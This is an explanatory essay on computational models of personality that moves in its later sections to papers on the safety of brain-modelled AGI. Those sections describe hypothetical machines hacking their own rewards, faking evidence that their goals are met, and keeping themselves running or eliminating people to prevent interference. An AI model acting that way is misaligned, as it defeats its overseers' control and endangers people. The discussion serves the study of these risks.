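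Factor analysis might not have recovered the structure of the motives, because behaviour also depends on changing situations and on a competition that only the strongest behaviour wins. Pickering's simulations showed that competition between systems can completely hide a real influence. In the 2017 network, the behaviour still reflected the structure of the motives well enough for factor analysis to find it. This supports the claim that stable motives could produce stable trait dimensions in people whose behaviour keeps changing.

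A simulation would be more informative if it took the clusters of behaviour from a source other than the Big Five. Researchers could also scramble the arrangement of motives to see whether the five factors disappear, or test whether the model reproduces the correlations among the Big Five. Extraversion and openness tend to go together in a broader factor called plasticity, while agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism form another called stability. Read and colleagues relate these two factors to the approach and avoidance systems. The case for the two systems would be stronger if both factors appeared in simulated behaviour without researchers building them in.

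### Variation within one person

In a 2017 journal article, also called *Virtual Personalities*, Read, Smith, Droutman and Miller used two computational models to show how someone with a stable personality can still behave very differently from one occasion to the next. In both models, behaviour depends on what the situation offers, what the person currently needs and which active motive prevails.

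The human results to match came from William Fleeson's experience-sampling studies of everyday life, in which each person varied at least as much as people differed from one another. Researchers often express this comparison as an intraclass correlation, the share of all the variation that lies between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{variance within people}}$$

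*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that 18% to 33% of the variation in momentary expressions of the Big Five is between people. The remaining 67% to 82% is within people, though some of that will be measurement error.

The simplified formula for wanting shows how stable differences between people can coexist with variation within each person. Suppose two people have the same sensitivity of 1.0 but baselines of 0.2 and 0.5. Over a week, the product of cue and need ranges from 0 to 0.8 for both and averages 0.3. Their average wanting is therefore 0.5 and 0.8, a stable difference of 0.3. Each person's wanting still varies over a range of 0.8, more than twice the difference between them.

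As Read and colleagues later put it, the models reproduce a high level of variation within simulated people. This is a fairly easy test for the theory to pass, because the modeller chooses how much the situations change and how much the people differ. Making the situations more alike, or the baselines more different, would raise the intraclass correlation without changing the theory. Random noise in behaviour would also increase variation within people.

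The order of events offers a better test. Wilt and Revelle (2022), in *It's About Time*, point out that the statistical models researchers commonly use for experience-sampling data ignore this order. If 100 people each give 100 reports, shuffling each person's reports doesn't change such a model's result. Wilt and Revelle also describe a classic study of parachutists, in which novices grew more anxious until they jumped, while experts became calmer between boarding the plane and jumping, and then more anxious shortly afterwards. The two groups' average anxiety would have been similar.

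If satiation affects the desire for company, a person should be less inclined to seek it after a long evening with friends and more inclined after a weekend alone. Random variation would not be expected to produce this pattern. Researchers could look for it in experience-sampling data, especially if they also asked people how lonely or tired they felt. Habit and mood would make the results harder to interpret, since a good evening might also make someone want another.

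Some rival accounts already account for change over time. *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* describes each person by a baseline, how much they vary around it, and "attractor strength", which concerns how long they take to return to it. This return closely resembles the drift back to baseline in Read and Miller's virtual characters of 2008. The paper's approach is easier to apply to real people because it summarises the course of a person's behaviour without specifying the needs and motives behind it.

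### Comparison with human data

In 2018, Read and colleagues described their work so far as "more akin to plausible computational models" and said the field now had to predict the behaviour of individuals whom researchers can measure. Functional MRI is of limited help because it cannot trace the exact path of signals through a circuit over time. Evidence about cause and effect would have to come partly from animal studies, in which researchers can intervene and record with fine electrodes.

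The group had developed a virtual dating game for men who have sex with men, with scenes representative of real situations involving sexual risk, and had studied players' brain activity. As a test, they proposed building a model of each man's choices in the game and comparing its predictions with his actual choices and changes in brain activity.

*Computational Phenotyping*, by Patzelt, Hartley and Gershman, describes a similar approach. A computational phenotype is a set of model parameters that researchers estimate from a person's behavioural and neural data. They look for the parameter values that best account for what the person did, and can then test the fitted model on choices not used in the fitting. Read's simulations mostly work in the opposite direction, with researchers choosing the parameter values and observing the behaviour that results.

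Fitting Read's network to a person would be difficult because different settings can produce the same behaviour. Someone who leaves a party early may have a low baseline for company or a sensitive avoidance system, or may have socialised all week or slept badly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to observe the same person in many situations, and preferably measure needs separately. A network with hundreds of adjustable links, fitted to only a few dozen choices, could also match those choices closely and still predict the next one badly.

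Brown reviews a 1998 network by Shoda and Mischel in which situations activate goals, plans and expectancies, which then produce behaviour. The network represents change within a person, but its units are not organised into larger systems like those for approach and avoidance. Brown concludes that it cannot show how broad differences between people arise. A 2007 network by Quek and Moskowitz is much narrower, but it did simulate two existing sets of human data. Its inputs are work roles such as boss and supervisee, and its outputs are dominant or submissive behaviour.

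Brown's own model combines Pickering's version of Gray's revised theory with a model by Revelle and Condon, in which cues strengthen tendencies to act and actions reduce them. It went further than Read's simulations in reproducing published findings, which fell into three groups. In the first, from two experiments by Smillie and colleagues, extraversion was related to feeling energetic while pursuing a reward but not to feeling pleasant while consuming one. In the second, the speed of progress towards goals partly accounted for the link between people's momentary personality and their mood. The third concerned differences in how far people feel energetic and tense at the same time.

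The experiments on extraversion would be an interesting test of Read's network because the contrast between pursuing and consuming a reward is close to Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. The 2018 version could address only the pursuit of rewards.

The median correlation between Brown's simulated effect sizes and the real ones was 0.73, so the model predicted fairly well which effects would be larger. A correlation does not show whether the simulated effects were the right size, because it would still be 1 if every simulated effect were twice as large as the real one. Brown also compared the results under different definitions of extraversion, and such choices give a modeller some room to improve the fit. The comparison used the results of whole studies and did not test predictions about individual participants. Even so, real data could have contradicted Brown's model, whereas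 a simulation that is not compared with human results cannot be tested in this way.

Read's group continued to develop the theory after 2018. *Virtual personalities and neural networks* (Miller, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the group's simulations and their implications. Read's USC Dornsife publication list includes a 2021 paper with B. J. Smith that proposes a simpler way to model incentive salience, or wanting, in Pavlovian learning. In 2023 Read and Miller published an article in the *Journal of Personality* on how behavioural regulation depends on interacting forces and predictive models.

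Judging by their titles, none of the journal articles listed since 2018 tests the personality network on individually measured people. A 2023 article by Liu, Read and colleagues suggests a possible starting point. It reported that conscientiousness and "prevention focus", a concern with avoiding bad outcomes, drive accurate responding when people have to detect a stimulus. Researchers could test whether a network with settings for avoidance and executive control predicts each participant's accuracy.

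## From simulated people to arguments about brain-modelled AGI

Read and Miller also applied their theory to software while they were developing their neural networks. From 2005 they worked with Wayne Zachary and others at the company CHI Systems on the Personality-Enabled Architecture for Cognition (PAC), a system for running characters in games and training simulations. Read later co-wrote two papers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Both concern how safe such a machine would be if its motives worked like a person's.

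### Software characters with motives

A PAC character has the same kinds of personality settings as one of Read and Miller's virtual personalities. *A Neurobiologically Inspired Model of Personality in an Intelligent Agent* (Read, Miller and colleagues, 2006) bases this design on the neurobiology of motivation and the structure of traits found in personality tests.

The neural networks learn from training pairs, but PAC's designers write its social knowledge as short stories made of linked actions, with numbers for how relevant each action is to each motive. A character compares what others are doing with its stories, then continues the matching story in the way that best suits its active motives.

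To choose an action, PAC keeps the two most active motives and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies the strength of each remaining motive by the action's relevance to it, and adds the products. Suppose a stranger in a bar offers Clara a drink (the numbers are invented). Her motive for company is at 0.7 and her motive to avoid rejection is at 0.5. Accepting has a relevance of 0.8 to company and 0.3 to avoiding rejection, so it scores 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. Making an excuse has a relevance of 0.1 to company and 0.6 to avoiding rejection, so it scores 0.37, and Clara accepts. Dana's motive for company is at 0.3 and her motive to avoid rejection is at 0.9. For her, accepting scores 0.51 and the excuse scores 0.57, so she declines.

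Under this rule, PAC counts how strongly an action bears on a motive but, oddly, ignores whether the action would help or harm that motive. An insult that ended the conversation could therefore score highly on Clara's motive for company. Read and colleagues thought the direction of the effect didn't matter for this purpose.

The first test of PAC used a very simple counter-insurgency scenario. Characters with identical knowledge behaved in a range of plausible ways because their motive settings differed. For a harder test in 2008, the researchers chose a "pick-up" in a bar. They asked 18 people to divide 42 typical behaviours into stages, and six stages emerged, from searching the room to "sealing the deal". The researchers then picked five motives that seemed central, including social interaction and avoiding loss of control. A believable character shows that the theory is useful to a game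 designer, but it is weak evidence about real people in bars because the researchers chose the motives themselves.

Read, Miller, Zachary and others from the PAC group also worked on controlling uncrewed vehicles through motives and affect (emotion), which extended the idea to machines that have no human personality to imitate. For example, a designer could let a vehicle's motive to finish a survey compete with its motive to avoid damage, instead of writing a rule for every combination of fuel, weather and threat.

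### Reasoning about a machine from human psychology

People who discuss AI safety often warn against anthropomorphism, the habit of assuming that a machine will think or feel as a person does. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), Jilk, Herd, Read and Randall O'Reilly, the creator of the Leabra architecture, argue for an exception in the case of neuromorphic AGI, a system that engineers build by imitating the essential computations of the human brain. If such a system works the way people do, then what psychologists know about people is evidence about the system too.

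The strength of that evidence depends on what the engineers copy. If they reproduced how the brain learns but left out hunger, affection and fear, human psychology might predict how the machine learned to recognise a person's face but not how it would treat that person. The 2017 paper does not always apply such a strict standard. One of its notes calls DeepMind's deep learning methods neuromorphic, although a deep learning system need not have any counterpart of human drives.

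Some critics consider neuromorphic AGI more dangerous than other designs. Jilk and colleagues reply that nobody could fully verify any AGI, because the world is unpredictable and no procedure can compute in advance whether every action would be acceptable. With a neuromorphic system, they argue, researchers could at least make comparisons with human beings. This is a fair answer to critics who demand complete proof only from neuromorphic designs, but some designs may still be possible to check more thoroughly than others, even if none can be fully verified.

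### Drives before concepts

A newborn has no concept of friendship, so it cannot want to be a good friend, but it can be hungry and it prefers looking at faces. Jilk and colleagues call such drives "pre-conceptual". The designer of a brain-modelled AGI has to build them in, because they direct the learning from which concepts later develop. Curiosity leads a child to explore, and a drive for social contact keeps it close to the people who will teach it to speak.

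The paper therefore argues that social drives may be necessary for human-like intelligence to develop, and that they give designers a starting point for making the machine friendly. It recommends building in drives for caregiving, affiliation and cooperation, so that the machine acquires prosocial values through contact with people.

Jilk and colleagues turn next to upbringing. They want the developing machine to have varied, positive contact with people and to see good moral examples. They cite, among other research, a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross in which children imitated an adult's aggression. They also cite a 2016 study by Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata in which preschoolers' willingness to wait for a reward depended on how they had seen an adult treat someone else. Both studies show that example matters to children, who already have human drives.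 A machine without those drives might learn from kind examples only how to look kind, which is a good reason to put the drives first.

Their third safeguard, satiation, should prevent the outcome in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, where a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If the first paperclip brings a reward of 1 and each further one brings half as much as the last, ten paperclips bring a total of about 1.998, and the total can never exceed 2. Almost any of the machine's other goals will then matter more than making another paperclip.

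Satiation is less reassuring if the machine still tries to maximise its expected reward. It might assign a 99.9% probability to having its ten paperclips, and still spend enormous resources on counting and guarding them to become slightly more certain. A machine built like Read's virtual personalities would be less likely to do this, because another motive can take over when one weakens, as when Ana leaves the party. However, needs in those models return after they are satisfied. A machine that expected its needs to return every day for a century might try to secure a century's supply of whatever satisfies them.

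Jilk and colleagues (2017) also dispute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. They argue that drives and intelligence would probably be intertwined in a neuromorphic AGI, because the drives shape what the system learns. Even if they are right about which minds this approach is likely to produce, Bostrom's thesis could still hold, because it concerns which minds are possible.

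Even if intelligence depended on social drives, that would not guarantee kindness. Some people with little empathy are highly capable, and con artists need a keen interest in other people. Jilk and colleagues could answer that even con artists learned language from someone who cared for them. That supports the claim that a developing mind needs social contact, but it leaves open whether the adult mind will care about anyone.

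### Four ways for goals to change

Even if designers give a machine friendly motives, those motives may change as it continues to learn. In their 2018 book chapter *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change and look for a remedy for each.

| Change | Example | Proposed remedy | Drawback of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift: the agent comes to want different things | Someone learns to like mushrooms | Fix the goals permanently | The agent may reinterpret its fixed goals |
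| Representation drift: the agent's concepts change, so it applies its goals differently | Someone decides that cows count as pets | Let value spread from one goal to related ones | Goals can drift |
| Motivation hacking: the agent deliberately edits its own motives or rewards | A machine gives itself the equivalent of a perfect drug | Judge every plan by present, fixed goals | Slow, and reinterpretation is again a danger |
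| Representation hacking: the agent deliberately makes its goals appear fulfilled | A machine that values rabbits simulates them instead of protecting real ones | Also define goals so that simulations cannot satisfy them | The goals become even harder to define |

When one thing regularly predicts a reward, it can become rewarding itself. This makes people adaptable, but it also leads to motivation drift. Money predicts food and comfort, so people come to pursue money for its own sake, sometimes while their neighbours go hungry. A designer could prevent this drift in a machine by fixing its goals and making it work out each time whether money would serve them.

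However, fixed goals have to refer to something, and the machine's understanding of the world will change. The chapter's example comes from a doctoral dissertation by Rao Pärnpuu, in which an agent has the goal of making as many diamonds as possible. A diamond seems easy to define as an arrangement of carbon atoms, but once the agent learns about quarks, it may no longer be clear what counts as a carbon atom in its new picture of the world. Human happiness is much harder to define. A machine that began by making people happy in ordinary ways might conclude, as it learned more, that forcing heroin on them would work better.

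Herd and colleagues suggest that the process that makes people's motives drift also partly protects them from this. For example, a Christian who helps the poor because God commands it will often go on helping them if she loses her faith, because helping has become valuable to her in its own right. Richard Loosemore has proposed a similar design for machines, in which a great many concepts have some motivational value and no single change of belief can overturn them all.

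The chapter's main conflict is over whether value should be able to spread by association. If it can, the machine's motives may drift, but they can survive a change in its beliefs. If it can't, the designers have to define every goal correctly in advance, in terms that will still make sense after the machine has learned far more than they know. Telling the machine to check with people before doing "anything I might not like" helps only a little, because it has to interpret that phrase too. A rigid definition of whom to obey gives outsiders something to exploit.

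Deliberate changes raise a different problem. Suppose a machine receives one unit of reward for each tree it plants. It predicts that it can either plant 100 trees or alter its reward system to register a million units while planting none. If it chooses plans by adding up future rewards, it will alter the system. But if it predicts the resulting state of the world and scores that state by its present goal, it will give the alteration zero because no trees get planted.

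Herd and colleagues point out that a machine pursuing only its own artificial reward could do worse than neglect its tree-planting. It would still have a reason to keep itself running, and it might eliminate people as the only certain way to prevent interference. Herd and colleagues are also not entirely convinced by the usual solution, because people value vague ideas such as "doing rewarding new things". A new source of effortless pleasure can therefore seem attractive even by people's current values.

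Judging every plan by its predicted results also takes a great deal of computing, and people seem to do it for only some decisions. For many others they rely on "model-free" learning, which records how well similar situations turned out in the past without predicting what will happen this time. Herd and colleagues consider a hybrid in which a machine uses the faster, model-free method to choose its lines of thought, but has to predict the full consequences before it acts. This would save computing, since most of the machine's choices are about what to think about next. The model-free method would also determine which dangerous plans the machine thought of, and which objections to them.

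These precautions don't cover cases like the rabbit example, where a machine judges outcomes by a fixed goal but may still manipulate its evidence about whether it has achieved that goal. The chapter describes a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to forbid actions that the agent expects to shift its model of the world. The agent could still look for evidence about the rabbits, but not in a way it expected to favour good news. Herd and colleagues think the idea might work but is complex enough to add risks of its own.

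The chapter ends with an unresolved dilemma. A human-like motivational system greatly reduces the danger from representation drift but leaves the machine open to motivation drift and both kinds of hacking. Fixed goals prevent motivation drift and make hacking less likely, but a single misunderstanding could be catastrophic. The chapter suggests that a neuromorphic system may be available much sooner than a workable system with hand-written goals, in which case developers could adopt it for practical reasons before anyone has properly compared the safety of the two.

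### The link to Read's own models

Read and Miller built PAC and explained which parts of the personality theory they used. The evidence of influence on the AGI papers is weaker. The 2017 paper cites Leabra, but neither paper cites PAC or any of the virtual personality networks.

Herd led a research project whose plan used the terms "motivational drift" and "representational drift". The Future of Life Institute's *Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems* lists a recommended grant of $98,400 for the project. Herd planned to put a neural network model of human decision-making in a highly simplified environment and observe how its behaviour changed as it learned. According to the institute's progress report, *AI Safety Research*, the base model was still maturing after the first year, and its developers were building it mainly to understand the neural basis of human decisions. The 2018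 chapter is a conceptual analysis and reports no results from such simulations.

The records establish that the two groups overlapped and worked together on related models, but not that the base model for the safety research was a personality network of Read's. O'Reilly's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a US National Institutes of Health grant, shared with Read and Miller, for a neural network model of risky decision-making. The grant began in October 2015, as did O'Reilly's part in Herd's project. But Herd and O'Reilly also published *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* in 2021 without Read as a co-author, and that title is closer to the progress report's description.

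Several ideas are also similar without any stated connection. PAC's seven motive systems include social bonding, exploration and play, and caring for others; the 2017 paper recommends curiosity, affiliation and caregiving. Satiation limits behaviour in both the later personality networks and the proposed AGI. Read may well have contributed these ideas as a co-author, but they were also common in the research both groups used. PAC and the 2017 paper both cite Douglas Kenrick's evolutionary work on motives, and the 2018 chapter, like Read's networks, draws on Kent Berridge's work on reward.

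The personality networks also cannot acquire new motives, which is the process that matters most in the 2018 chapter. Read's simulated college student can learn that a library offers a chance of achievement, but it cannot develop a motive to collect stamps. To simulate motivation drift, researchers would have to let the list of motives grow.

### Building the right drives

The AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also thinks that human social instincts could be a route to safe brain-like AGI, but considers the technical problem unsolved. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) describes a "reward function slot" in the machine's source code, where programmers can put whatever code they like. The wrong code would make the machine callously indifferent to whether people live or die, and Byrnes writes that "no one knows" what the right code is.

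In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes divides the possible contents of that slot into things plausibly essential to general intelligence, such as an innate drive for curiosity, and other drives that humans happen to have, such as a drive to be kind to one's friends. On this view, a programmer could leave kindness out and still get an intelligent machine. Jilk and colleagues, in their 2017 argument, expect the drives that promote social interaction to be much harder to separate from intelligence. Even if they are right about a drive for company, a drive for kindness could still be optional.

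In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes sets out two research paths, one of which starts by reverse-engineering innate human drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses how to transplant such drives into a machine's source code. It also shows how indirectly these drives can work. For example, someone may become proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because the older children at school admire that knowledge, or because a love of the films has become part of how they see themselves. Byrnes thinks the second source of pride helps explain why some people care about finding and sharing the truth, a trait that designers may want in an AGI.

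Read's networks cannot supply the missing code, because they skip the hardest part. The simulated student receives "friend" as a ready-made feature of the situation, whereas a real machine would have to work out from sights and sounds who is a friend, whether that friend is suffering, and why the suffering should matter. Programmers can learn from the 2017 paper that they need to build a caregiving drive, but not how to build it.

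Even a faithful copy of human motivation could turn out badly. Read's virtual personalities share one network but differ widely, so a human-like design does not determine what kind of person a machine will resemble. PAC's seven systems include dominance as well as caring. Herd and colleagues write that most people are "arguably" benevolent enough to use nearly unlimited power well, but they offer no evidence for this. People are restrained partly by their dependence on others, who can refuse to help, retaliate or leave. A machine that needed nobody's cooperation would have human motives without that restraint.
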